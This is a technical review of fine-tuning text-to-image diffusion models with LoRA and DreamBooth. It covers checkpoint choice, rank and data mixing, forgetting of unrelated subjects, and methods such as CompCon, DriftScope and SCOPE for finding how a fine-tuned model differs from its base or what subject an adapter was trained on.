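This is a clear counterexample if "level" means closeness to the training images. It is less clear under Wang and Gao's definition, because noisy patterns probably also move the pictures further from the base model's. The mean embedding shift could keep growing while the learned style weakens, so the total shift and the level of an individual aspect need separate checks.

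It is hard to tell whether Wang and Gao's models reached this stage. Their synthetic dataset has 400 images in 15 styles, or about 27 per style. If each step used one image, 200 steps would be only about seven per image. Wu and colleagues found their models undertrained at 100 steps per image and often corrupted at 250. But Wang and Gao's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was 0.0001. That is typical for LoRA but 50 times the rate Wu, Zhang and Wu used for DreamBooth. If Wang and Gao trained every weight of the denoising network at that rate, their last few checkpoints may have been overfitted.

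FineXL's rankings mostly followed the number of steps, which somewhat supports the assumption. If the assumption were wrong, FineXL would look worse than it is. For example, if the true levels at 160 and 180 steps were in reverse order, a perfect explanation would appear to misplace two of the ten models by one place each, giving an average error of 0.2 places.

It is better to check the order of the checkpoints before using it as ground truth. A researcher can repeat the training with several random seeds, measure the outputs at each checkpoint with an encoder other than the one under test, and drop any stage where the measured value falls or the runs give conflicting results.

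### Aspects that appear early or late

Even when the total shift rises steadily, its parts may rise at different rates. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) measures how many training steps small diffusion models take to learn each concept when trained from scratch on simple images that differ in colour and size. The models learn a concept faster when it changes the pixels more, so they learn colour faster when the contrast between two colours is higher.

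The contrast can even determine which concept the model learns first. In a similar experiment, *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that the outputs temporarily shift towards the concept with the stronger signal before reaching the right combination. The error falls, rises and then falls again. If fine-tuning follows the same pattern, the level of one aspect could overshoot and come back down without any overfitting. That is uncertain, because a large base model has already learned about colour and size before fine-tuning starts.

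*Style-CCL* (2026), which trains LoRA adapters on FLUX to transfer styles, gives more direct evidence. It finds that changes to what a picture depicts come early and changes to its texture come late. Training on both at once also makes the texture harder to learn. An early checkpoint of an oil-painting adapter might therefore produce the right kinds of figures and objects but hardly any brushwork.

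Soboleva and colleagues trace some of these differences to the noise levels used in training. They trained SDXL adapters on only part of the noise range, which runs from 0 for a clean image to 1,000 for pure noise. Adapters trained between 800 and 1,000 learned the subject's shape and proportions but also quickly memorised the pose and background. Training between 500 and 800 gave better details but worse proportions. A boot, for instance, kept its fittings but became too short. Training below 500 produced outputs that followed the prompt best but did not reproduce the subject well.

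Shape and background thus depend on the same noisy stage, so it is hard to learn one without the other from a single picture. This may be why the cat's flower appeared so early.

### Learning rate, rank and the number of images

Yeh and colleagues found that, within a reasonable range, raising the learning rate had much the same effect as training for longer, but extra training could not make up for a very low rate. Increasing an adapter's capacity also acted like longer training, as long as its scaling factor grew with its rank. With the scaling factor fixed at 1, the effect could reverse.

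Soboleva and colleagues measured the effect of rank on newer models. The table's subject score is the CLIP similarity between the outputs and the real subject with backgrounds masked, and its prompt score is the CLIP similarity between the outputs and their prompts.

| Rank | SDXL subject | SDXL prompt | FLUX subject | FLUX prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.890 | 0.250 | 0.890 | 0.263 |
| 16 | 0.900 | 0.243 | 0.905 | 0.264 |
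| 64 | 0.901 | 0.232 | 0.884 | 0.247 |

For SDXL, raising the rank from 16 to 64 hardly improved the subject and made the model follow prompts less closely. For FLUX, the same change worsened both the subject and prompt following. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a similar pattern in SDXL images of a yellow clock. Adapters of rank 8 and 64 often produced the wrong colour, while the rank 512 adapter did not produce the requested background and still failed to draw the numeral 3 in some pictures.

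The learning rate may explain part of this. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that, in one common setup, the best learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the rank. Going from rank 4 to rank 64 would then require a rate four times lower. Soboleva and colleagues used the same rate for every SDXL adapter, so it may have been too high for the high-rank ones.

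Rank also seems to matter less when there is plenty of data. *Prompt to Polyp* (2025) tried ranks from 4 to 256 on medical images with FLUX and Kandinsky 2.2. For X-rays, which had a much larger training set, rank had a negligible effect on FID. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the relationship between rank and quality as poorly understood, and notes that many people copy a value from work on language models.

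The number of training images has a more predictable effect. When Soboleva and colleagues trained on one, two and three pictures of each subject, with varied backgrounds, the prompt score at rank 64 rose from 0.232 to 0.245 and then 0.251, while the subject score stayed at about 0.90. When the background changes from picture to picture, the model is less likely to learn it as part of the subject.

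Training on more images also delays copying. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, 2025) reports that the training time before a diffusion model starts to memorise is proportional to the size of its training set. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that the time between when a model starts producing good new images and when it starts memorising training images also grows with the size of the set. Neither result is specific to adapters, but both suggest that someone who doubles the number of images can train for roughly twice as many steps before copying starts.

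### Mixing styles in the training set

The number of training steps controls how much the whole model changes, but it can't make one aspect strong and another weak. To do that, Wang and Gao varied the training data. They combined images in two styles with images made by the base model, which represent no change, and treated each style's share of the training set as its level.

With three levels per style, there are six possible training sets. If the levels are none, half and all of the set, the sets are:

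| First style | Second style | Base-model images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

The other three combinations would need more than 100% of the set, so the design can't produce a model with both styles at full strength. Someone could easily train such a model, though, on images that are both vivid and abstract. A method that performs well on these six combinations might still fail on it.

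A style's share of the training set is also only a rough guide to its level in the outputs. If half the training images have a slight warm tint and the other half are black-and-white woodcuts, the woodcuts will change the outputs much more, and the tint may need more steps to appear. An explanation that gives the woodcut style a much higher score than the tint could therefore be correct.

The proportions can also change. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained models of different depths on celebrity portraits labelled 58.32% female and 41.68% male. Deeper models exaggerated the imbalance. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) finds that the sampler and its settings can also strengthen or weaken such a bias without retraining. For example, a style in 60% of the training images might appear in 70% of the outputs with one sampler and 60% with another.

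### Mixture or blend

Suppose one model produces a mixture, with half of its pictures fully in watercolour and the rest exactly as the base model would draw them. Another produces a blend, giving every picture a half-strength watercolour look. If full watercolour counts as 1, the average is 0.5 for both models, and so is the mean embedding shift along "watercolour". FineXL would assign them the same level, even though they would be very different to use.

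The formula from FineXtract describes a blend. Let the base model's pictures form a bell curve around 0, and the training images one around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the formula gives a single bell curve around 2. A mixture would instead be

$$p(x)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{base}}(x)+\lambda\,q(x),$$

which has one peak at 0, another at 4 and very little at 2. The averages are identical, but the standard deviation is 1 for the blend and about 2.2 for the mixture.

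A model trained on half watercolours and half base-model images may produce some images that fall between the two styles, although in principle it should learn to produce one or the other, because no training image is halfway between them. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) trained a small diffusion model on numbers from three separate clusters and generated 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was almost no training data. These samples became rarer with more training data and with wider gaps between clusters. Fine-tuning sets are tiny by comparison, so two similar styles could plausibly blend.

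Captions also affect the outputs. If every watercolour has "landscape" in its caption and the base-model images show people, the fine-tuned model may produce landscapes in watercolour and leave portraits unchanged. The outputs for any one prompt would then show no mixture, but the average over a varied list of prompts could still be 0.5.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator can generate several matched pairs for each prompt and project each pair's embedding difference onto the concept vector for "watercolour". A blend gives one cluster of values around the middle, while a mixture gives two clusters for the same prompt. If the clusters belong to different prompts, the style depends on the prompt. Individual embeddings are noisy, so two clusters may merge into one broad hump, and it also helps to look at about 50 pictures and count the clear watercolours.

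### Whether mixed data weakens learning

Wu, Zhang and Wu also tested how mixing affects the quality of a fine-tuned model. They built ten training sets, each with five photographs of an object and five paintings, and compared the results with those from unmixed sets. Mixing lowered the models' DINO similarity to the training images, a measure of fidelity, from 0.533 to 0.266, and lowered an image quality score from 0.697 to 0.447. They conclude that mixed data is harder for the model to learn.

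The fall in fidelity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard DINO score averages similarity over every pairing of an output with a training image. If a model learned both the object and the paintings perfectly and generated each half of the time, half of the pairs would compare an object with a painting. If the matching pairs had a similarity of 0.533 and the others about zero, the average would be 0.267, almost exactly the reported figure.

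The same calculation also fits the results of an experiment with training sets that mixed paintings by different artists. The score was 0.458 with one artist per set, 0.387 with two and 0.343 with five. If the similarity between an output in one artist's style and a painting by another were 0.316, models that learned each style as well as they would from a single-artist set would score 0.387 with two artists and 0.344 with five. The lower scores are therefore not evidence that the models learned any individual style less well.

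Other measurements do suggest some harm. The quality score also fell, and this averaging can't explain that because the score doesn't involve the training images. FineXtract also recovered fewer training images from the models trained on objects and paintings, 18% against 55%. Unrelated pairs don't lower that rate, because it uses only the closest match to each training image. With mixed artists, however, the rate stayed between 20% and 23%. Mixing very different material probably makes learning harder, but the halved fidelity score exaggerates the effect.

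To check a model trained on mixed data, it is better to compare each output with the training images of the same kind, or to match each training image with its nearest output.

### Choosing a checkpoint or changing the data

Artists were choosing intermediate checkpoints before text-to-image fine-tuning became common. Broad, Berns and colleagues (2021), in *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*, report that several artists independently discovered the practice with an older type of generator. They took a model trained on one kind of image, such as faces, trained it on another, and stopped partway, when the outputs combined the two. Some results were horrifying, which was part of their appeal. Berns, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes*, describe the stopping point as the moment when the blend looks best.

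A maker can do this more systematically by running the same probe prompts and seeds through the base model and each checkpoint, then plotting the level of every aspect. All the checkpoints need the same list of concepts. If FineXL made a new list each time, the level of "vibrant" could change just because a different set of words was sharing the shift. Suppose someone is training an adapter on ink drawings, many of them set in pine forests, and gets these results:

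| Training steps | "ink outlines" | "pine forest" | Prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The last 100 steps added only 0.03 to the outlines but 0.27 to the forest, and the model began to ignore its prompts. The checkpoint at 200 steps looks like the best compromise. If its outlines are too faint, the maker could train more checkpoints between 200 and 300 steps, but no checkpoint on this curve has both the strongest outlines and no forest.

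A model that has learned almost nothing can have a very high prompt score, so the prompt score alone is not a sufficient guide. *Anchor to Expand* (2025) attributes one standard method's high prompt score to how little it learned. Ram and colleagues therefore picked checkpoints by combining the prompt score $P$ with the DINO subject score $D$ in an F1 score, $2PD/(P+D)$, which is high only when both are reasonably high. The two scores don't affect F1 equally, though. At the average scores for DreamBooth, 0.296 for the prompt and 0.659 for the subject, raising the prompt score by 0.01 increases F1 about five times as much as raising the subject score by 0.01.

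The choice of encoder can also change which model scores best. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) compares models trained on a style with different strengths of a penalty for departing from the base model. CLIP's style scores were best at a strength of 0.25, but 0.5 was best according to a DINOv2 comparison, a VLM judge and a measure of content preservation. The study chose 0.5, on the grounds that CLIP measured only closeness to the style. Someone who used CLIP both to select a checkpoint and to explain it would not notice such a disagreement.

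If an unwanted aspect grows stronger along with the wanted one, stopping training earlier weakens both, so changing the data is better. In the example, the maker could replace some of the forest scenes with ink drawings of streets and rooms. Mentioning the forest in the captions may also help, since the model can then connect it with the word "forest" instead of the style. Yeh and colleagues captioned their training images this way, listing what each picture contained except features of the concept itself.

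Adding base-model images is a less precise remedy. It may reduce the forest, but it also weakens the ink outlines, and some pictures in the resulting mixture may have no outlines.

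## Finding the prompts under which the models differ

A side effect like the pine forest is easy to notice if it appears for most of the probe prompts. Other changes appear only for a few kinds of prompt, such as those that mention sadness or office work, and a fixed list can miss them.

Suppose fine-tuning has no effect on 98% of prompts and moves the embeddings for the other 2% by a length of 1, all in the same direction. The mean embedding shift then has a length of only 0.02. In the earlier control example, two sets of base-model images differed by 0.04 to 0.07 by chance, so nobody would notice this shift. A list of 100 randomly chosen probe prompts also has a 13% chance of containing no affected prompts.

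Average quality scores have the same weakness. *PureCC* (2026), which presents a method for teaching a generator new subjects and styles, uses the change in average scores for prompt-matching and image quality as one measure of how well the original model's abilities survive. If a model became better at drawing dogs and equally worse at drawing bicycles, those averages could stay the same.

The simplest way to find these prompts is to look at the matched pairs that differ most. Laria and colleagues did this with their 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, comparing the images in each pair by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Almost all the prompts showed some change, and a long tail of pairs had little in common. In one of these pairs, the content, colours and composition had all changed, and the fine-tuned model's image no longer matched the prompt.

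A low similarity can also come from a chance change in composition, so it is best to retest the prompts at the bottom of the list with new seeds. It also doesn't prove that the model learned anything. Laria and colleagues compressed a generator by storing its weights less precisely, which teaches it nothing, and the similarities fell in much the same way. Both models should therefore run at the same numerical precision.

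### Damage to unrelated subjects

Laria and colleagues use the term open-world forgetting for changes that fine-tuning causes across everything a model had already learned, including subjects very different from those in the fine-tuning pictures. These changes are hard to find because no list of test subjects can cover everything the model learned.

To measure the damage, they used the generators as image classifiers. The program adds noise to a real photograph $x_0$ and has the network predict the noise once for each possible label $c$, such as "tulip" or "rose". It then chooses the label with the lowest average denoising error:

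$$\hat c=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_s,c)\rVert^2.$$

A model that has learned what tulips look like should predict the noise added to a photograph of a tulip more accurately when the label is "tulip". The table gives the average accuracy of the ten DreamBooth models described earlier. The worst-class drop is the largest loss of accuracy for any class, in percentage points.

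| Test set | Base model | DreamBooth | Worst-class drop | DreamBooth with drift correction | Worst-class drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.6% | 75.9% | 32.4 | 81.0% | 14.0 |
| STL10 | 93.0% | 91.3% | 18.6 | 93.4% | 4.4 |
| Flowers | 50.0% | 46.6% | 64.0 | 49.3% | 42.0 |
| Pets | 86.9% | 82.6% | 36.4 | 86.6% | 17.1 |
| ObjectNet | 28.5% | 25.3% | 56.0 | 27.7% | 42.0 |
| Food | 71.1% | 65.5% | 56.0 | 69.1% | 44.0 |
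| Aircraft | 23.4% | 19.4% | 58.0 | 21.4% | 48.0 |

The average losses were modest, about 2 to 6 points, but some classes nearly disappeared. For instance, the fine-tuned models confused vacuum cleaners with microwaves, drills and laptops. A few classes improved.

The worst-class figures probably exaggerate the damage, because the largest of many drops will be big even if most of the variation is due to chance. The drift-corrected models lost less than one point on average on Flowers, but their worst class lost 42. Classifying the same photographs twice with the base model, using fresh noise each time, would show how much of this is due to chance. The test also measures only how well a model predicts the noise added to real photographs, so someone would have to generate images to find out whether the prompt "vacuum cleaner" now produces a microwave.

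The DreamBooth models had also trained on regularization pictures, which are meant to limit such damage. CIFAR10 accuracy was 63.2% without these pictures, 76.1% with 50 and still only 77.1% with 2,000. Changing the background colour in the training set also altered the colours of unrelated subjects. When Laria and colleagues repeated the 10,000-prompt comparison with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [dev] and Sana, the similarities fell in much the same way, so newer generators have the problem too.

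### Whether FID and KID can detect it

In later experiments published with DriftScope, several of the same researchers found that FID and KID barely changed for fine-tuned models that still worked, even though many sparse-autoencoder scores were extreme and accuracy on some classes fell by up to 18.9 points. They conclude that overall measures can't reveal this kind of damage, because FID and KID change noticeably only once the model is almost unusable.

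That conclusion is too strong, because KID easily detected the changes in the 2024 experiments, where Laria and colleagues computed it separately for each prompt. It was 2.79 for forests and 0.61 for chairs, showing that forests had changed more, and it never exceeded 0.05 for the control. Pooling many subjects in one score hides the damage. The later experiments also used LoRA adapters, which may have changed the models less.

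In the later experiments, the accuracy of DreamBooth models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed by an average of −2.88 points on Flowers-102, which has 102 classes, with a standard deviation of 12.21. It is unclear whether this is the spread across flower classes or across models that learned different subjects. The ten models from 2024 had a standard deviation of only 2.49 points on Flowers, which suggests that 12.21 refers to classes. But with that much spread over 102 classes, one would expect the worst class to lose more than 30 points, and the reported maximum is 18.9. Under either reading, some individual changes were much larger than the average, but 12.21 shouldn't be quoted as a measure of how much flower classes vary.

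### How CompCon searches

CompCon, the method in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, looks for the kinds of prompts under which two models differ. It pairs a visual attribute, such as "flames", with a description, such as "strong emotions", of the prompts that bring out that attribute in only one of the models.

A vision-language model first proposes attributes, as described earlier. For each attribute $a$ and prompt $p$, CompCon then computes the CLIP similarity $s_1$ between the attribute and the first model's image, and the similarity $s_2$ for the second model's image. The divergence score is

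$$z(a,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_1>t \text{ and } s_1-s_2>\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $t$ checks that the first image shows the attribute, and $\delta$ checks that the second shows it clearly less. With $t=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, a prompt counts as diverging if the similarities to "flames" are 0.26 and 0.19. If they are 0.15 and 0.08, the gap is the same, but probably neither image contains flames, so the score is 0. If they are 0.27 and 0.25, both images probably contain flames, and the score is again 0.

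An attribute's overall score is the share of prompts with a divergence score of 1. This score doesn't have to be high, because the aim is to find differences that affect only some prompts. In one test, attributes invented at random scored at most 1%, compared with 15% for real ones.

Because each prompt scores 0 or 1, CompCon can miss a small change that affects every image. If every picture becomes slightly grainier and its similarity to "grainy" rises by 0.03, no prompt passes the second threshold. The mean embedding shift detects such a change much better, so it makes sense to use both.

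For each promising attribute, CompCon then improves its description of the affected prompts over several rounds:

1. It samples up to 25 prompts that showed the difference and 25 that didn't. GPT-4o describes what the affected prompts have in common.
2. GPT-4o writes 25 new prompts that fit the description but don't mention the attribute.
3. Both models generate three images for each new prompt. The prompt counts as diverging if most of its image pairs do.
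4. CompCon records the share of new prompts that diverge and adds all 25 to its collection for the next round.

The search returns the description with the highest share, but drops an attribute if no description exceeds 10% within five rounds. Without the ban on mentioning the attribute, the search could settle on prompts that ask for flames outright, which would only show which model is better at drawing flames on request.

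### Wet streets and women with glasses

The researchers used CompCon to compare PixArt-α with SDXL-Lightning, a fast generator derived from SDXL. The starting prompts combined an art style, an adjective and a subject, as in "a sketch of a sad robot". The search greatly increased the share of new prompts that produced each difference:

| Attribute | Model that produced it | First round | Final round |
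|---|---|---|---|
| Wet streets | PixArt-α | 8% | 52% |
| Circular mandala designs | SDXL-Lightning | 12% | 76% |
| Decay | PixArt-α | 8% | 44% |

With 25 prompts per round, the number for wet streets rose from 2 to 13, which is unlikely to be chance. The description also became more useful, going from art styles and emotional adjectives at first to bleak, desolate city scenes by the end.

The 52% applies to prompts written to bring out the difference, so it doesn't mean that PixArt adds wet streets to half of people's pictures. Choosing the best round also inflates the result. If ten descriptions all had a true rate of 40% and were tested on 25 prompts each, the best would typically score about 55%. Testing the chosen description on perhaps 100 fresh prompts would give a reliable rate.

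The result for decay shows the need to examine both models. Many of the decay prompts described abandoned places, and SDXL-Lightning often failed to make them look run-down. The difference is real, but it comes at least partly from SDXL-Lightning not following the prompt. Similarly, if an attribute is more common in a fine-tuned model's images, the model may have learned to add it or may have become better at following prompts that imply it.

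The researchers also started from 252 prompts about people's jobs, such as "A woman who works as a baker". PixArt tended to draw old men for traditional occupations. SDXL-Lightning often drew women in office jobs with glasses, but not men. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew more African American people in media jobs than the model it was compared with. Checking only for differences in age and gender would probably miss the glasses. OpenBias, a system that audits one model at a time, did not propose checking for them either.

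These comparisons can't show what caused the differences, because the models were mostly trained separately and differ in design. In a comparison of four models, PixArt and Playground 2.5 drew flames for strong emotions, while SDXL-Lightning and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 drew women with glasses and short hair for office jobs. The researchers suspect that PixArt and Playground behave alike because both teams selected highly aesthetic training images. That is plausible, but testing it would require changing only the training images. A fine-tuned model differs from its own base only in the fine-tuning, so if only the fine-tuned model draws wet streets for sad prompts, the fine-tuning must be the cause.

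CompCon's mistakes often come from CLIP. It counted some prompts as diverging for "formal attire" when both images showed it, and for "glowing red eyes" when neither did. The descriptions can also be incomplete. In one case, most of the generated prompts used alliteration, such as "horrified hamburger", but the description didn't mention it, so it's unclear whether alliteration contributed to the difference.

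The starting prompts also strongly influence the descriptions. Short, abstract prompts led to abstract descriptions, while the narrower set about jobs led to more specific ones. The researchers recommend starting with mostly unambiguous prompts from one domain. For a fine-tuned model, the sensible domain is the one people will use it in.

Finding the attributes with GPT-4o costs about $0.50, and each further round costs about $0.02 per attribute, so pursuing ten attributes for five rounds each would cost about $1.50 in total. Time is the bigger constraint, because each round takes around five minutes and those 50 rounds would take over four hours if run one after another.

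### How DriftScope searches

CompCon needs only the models' images, while DriftScope uses their cross-attention maps, which link words to regions of the image. DriftScope searches for words that make the base and fine-tuned models' maps differ most.

The search starts with a sentence such as "A photo of a", followed by a blank. A masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, chooses the word. In front of the sentence, DriftScope places a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers that influence the choice without being words themselves. Both generators process the completed sentence from the same starting noise, and DriftScope computes the disagreement

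$$D(p)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert A^{(\ell)}_{\text{base}}(p,z_i)-A^{(\ell)}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(p,z_i)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention map in layer $\ell$, $z_i$ is the starting noise for seed $i$, and $S$ is the number of seeds. It then adjusts the soft prompt in the direction that increases $D$. A word is normally an all-or-nothing choice, which would block this kind of adjustment, so the program uses a smooth approximation during the search. The two generators' weights don't change.

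In the experiments, the developers ran the search 100 times for each of five sentences and kept the five words that appeared most often. Reversing the objective gave a list of the least affected words. The developers describe DriftScope as needing no model internals beyond standard attention outputs, but the search also sends gradients through both generators, so it needs both sets of weights.

To save time, each search runs only the first four denoising steps, which mainly determine a picture's content and layout. DriftScope may therefore miss words for which fine-tuning changed only the pictures' texture or brushwork.

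### How well DriftScope's rankings hold up

The developers checked the ranking by generating 100 images per word from both models, with matched seeds. If the ranking is right, the two models' images should differ more for the most affected words than for the least affected ones. In the table, a lower CLIP similarity and a higher LPIPS mean a larger difference. SPM is a method for removing a concept, such as nudity, from a generator.

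| Modified model | CLIP similarity, most affected | CLIP similarity, least affected | LPIPS, most affected | LPIPS, least affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

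The ranking works well for SPM, and the affected words make sense, since removing nudity affected "body", "woman" and "goddess". The gaps are small for DreamBooth and almost disappear for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The word lists for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are also doubtful. For a model that had learned a car, the most affected words were "girl", "woman", "man", "child" and "boy", and the least affected were "girl", "man", "boy", "baby" and "woman". Four of the five words are on both lists, so the lists don't show what the fine-tuning damaged. The dog model's lists have no words in common, and its most affected words include "bible", "dragon" and "devil", but the overall separation is weak, so these lists are hard to trust without looking at the pictures.

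The search may also favour certain words regardless of what the model has learned. "Target" is among the most affected words for four of the six DreamBooth models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose subjects include a sofa and a toy unicorn. The search is useful only if the images change more for DriftScope's words than for randomly chosen nouns, which would be worth testing.

Stable Diffusion 3.5's images scored higher than version 2.1's on a combined measure of quality and prompt-matching, both for the most affected words (0.69 against 0.39) and for the least affected (0.71 against 0.42). The developers also suggest that the gap for the most affected words shows version 3.5 is more robust. But the gap is nearly as large for the least affected words, so it may mostly reflect that the newer generator is better.

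DriftScope also fails when a modification has badly damaged the whole model, because the attention maps then differ for nearly every word. Ordinary probe prompts are enough to reveal such damage.

### Grouping prompts and pictures together

*PromptSplit*, a third approach, looks for groups of affected prompts in an existing collection. It embeds each prompt and each picture, then multiplies every number in the prompt's embedding by every number in the picture's. The resulting list of products represents the pair.

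The fine-tuned model in the earlier example draws dogs for "cat" and cats for "dog". If (1, 0) represents a cat and (0, 1) a dog, in both prompts and pictures, the base model's combinations are (1, 0, 0, 0) for a cat prompt with a cat picture and (0, 0, 0, 1) for a dog prompt with a dog picture. The fine-tuned model's are (0, 1, 0, 0) for a cat prompt with a dog picture and (0, 0, 1, 0) for a dog prompt with a cat picture. Both models produce the same set of pictures, but they have no combinations in common.

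For real data, *PromptSplit* computes a covariance matrix of these combinations for each model and subtracts one matrix from the other. The leading eigenvectors of the result are the directions of greatest difference, and they identify groups of prompts that the models treat differently. With 512 numbers in each embedding, each picture has 262,144 products, so the method uses mathematical shortcuts to avoid handling the full matrix.

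*PromptSplit* also works on text. When it compared Qwen 3's and Gemma 3's answers to trivia questions, one group consisted of questions about who had played or voiced a character. Qwen 3 answered "Morgan Freeman" to all four of the examples shown, while Gemma 3 named four different people. A reader can see at once what the questions in such a group have in common, but *PromptSplit* can only find groups already present in the collection, and it doesn't generate new prompts to test the reader's interpretation.

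### Choosing a method

If someone plans to use a fine-tuned model for a known purpose, the best prompts for comparing it with the base model are the ones they intend to use. A children's illustrator, for example, can run 200 typical prompts through both models and inspect the pairs of images with the lowest similarity. Searching for other prompts is unnecessary unless the intended ones are likely to change.

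If the fine-tuned model is available only through a website, DriftScope and the classification test cannot be used. *PromptSplit* suits someone who already has thousands of prompts and pictures, and CompCon suits someone who has only a few hundred prompts and wants a description in words. Both are easier to use when the website lets users fix the seed, but neither requires it.

A maker who has the weights can start with the classification test if they are worried about recognisable subjects, such as breeds of dog or types of aircraft. The test is systematic, but it needs labelled photographs and covers only the chosen classes. DriftScope is more useful for suggesting words that nobody thought to check. Its results for DreamBooth were weak, so it should come after the less demanding comparisons, and its suggestions need confirming with new images. A word near the top of its list may also be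 close to what the maker meant to teach, as "dog" was for one of the dog models.

None of these searches is likely to find a rare trigger word such as "sks". GPT-4o would probably not write it in a prompt, and a language model filling in "A photo of a" would normally produce an ordinary noun. All of these searches could therefore miss changes that depend on such a word.

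## Identifying the main subject the model was trained on

Training an adapter on a trigger word changes its weights, whether or not anyone later uses the word in a prompt. Someone with the adapter file can therefore look for its main subject (the person, character, object or style its maker set out to teach) even if ordinary prompts never produce it.

### Why the largest change can mislead

Suppose someone trains an adapter on 30 flash photographs of a friend. Every caption begins with "mira_01 woman" and then describes the pose, the clothes and the room, but none mentions the flash. The model ties the face to the trigger word "mira_01", because no other word in the captions accounts for it. It may tie the harsh light to the trigger word too, but the light can also spread to "woman" and to photographs in general. An investigator who runs 100 prompts without "mira_01" may therefore find harsh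 light in most of the pictures and the friend's face in none, so that the largest difference from the base model's outputs is a side effect of the training rather than its main subject.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that plain captions rarely reveal whose face a model has learned. They trained adapters on 50 celebrities, captioned photographs of each celebrity automatically, and used the captions as prompts. An image classifier recognised the right person for only 3 of the 50 celebrities (6%). It recognised 76% when a program called PEZ searched for better prompts, so the classifier was not the main problem. For cartoon characters, plain captions were enough in 66% of cases. A caption can probably describe a yellow boy with spiky hair well enough to produce Bart Simpson, but it can't describe an individual face that well.

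Guessing the trigger word is impractical because there are about 209 billion possible strings of eight lower-case letters alone. Yuan and colleagues collected the metadata of 100,200 LoRA adapters on Civitai and found that most gave no trigger word, so it often can't be looked up either.

### Singular vectors

A LoRA adapter adds the product $BA$ to a weight matrix. Call this product $\Delta W$. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

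$$\Delta W=\sum_j \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Part $j$ measures how much of the input direction $v_j$ is present, multiplies that by the strength $\sigma_j$, and adds that much of the output direction $u_j$. The input directions (the right singular vectors) are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions (the left singular vectors). The strengths are ordered from largest to smallest, so the adapter responds most strongly to $v_1$, the leading input direction.

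Take an adapter that adds

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 1.6\\ -0.4 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The adapter's leading input direction is (0.6, 0.8), with strength 2 and output direction (1, 0). Its other input direction is (−0.8, 0.6), with strength 0.5 and output direction (0, 1). For the input (0.6, 0.8), the adapter adds (2, 0). For the input (−0.8, 0.6), which has the same length, it adds only (0, 0.5).

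Some of the matrices that a LoRA changes take the encoded prompt as their input. For these, a program can calculate how strongly the adapter responds to any word without generating a picture. For an encoded word $z$,

$$\lVert\Delta W z\rVert^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{\top}z)^2.$$

If the text encoder turned "mira" into (0.6, 0.8) and "table" into (−0.8, 0.6), the adapter's response to "mira" would be four times as large as its response to "table".

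A program should decompose the product of $A$ and $B$ rather than read the matrices separately, because infinitely many pairs give the same adapter. For example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves the adapter unchanged. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) used the decomposition to give all equivalent pairs one standard form, and trained a network to predict attributes of the training pictures, such as facial features, from the adapter alone. For faces, it reached an AUROC of 0.896, whereas a simple network that received the raw matrices reached 0.516, barely above chance. An earlier network that handles the ambiguity differently reached 0.895, so the gain probably comes from resolving the ambiguity rather than from the particular design. Bird attributes were harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.737.

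### How SCOPE finds a prompt

SCOPE, the method that Qiu and colleagues developed, searches for a prompt that brings out the main subject. A good prompt should meet three criteria:

- **Coherence:** the fine-tuned model's pictures for different seeds resemble one another.
- **Distinctiveness:** they differ from the base model's pictures.
- **Alignment:** the encoded prompt lies close to the adapter's leading input directions.

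A side effect that appears reliably would also meet the first two, but the third should favour whatever training reinforced most often. The third also takes by far the least computation to check, so SCOPE starts with it and generates no pictures until it has a shortlist.

For each relevant matrix, SCOPE takes the two leading input directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, scales the encoded word $\hat h$ to length 1 and computes $(v_1^{\top}\hat h)^2(v_2^{\top}\hat h)^2$. Because this is a product, a word has to align with both directions to score highly. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 give a score of 0.04, while cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 give only 0.0064.

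The search has three steps:

1. Text encoders often split names into fragments, so SCOPE joins up to three fragments into new words. This is how it can arrive at "chunli", for the video-game character Chun-Li.
2. It sorts the matrices into three groups: those in the text encoder, those in the first half of the image network and those in the second half. For each group it keeps the 30 best words and 20 best phrases.
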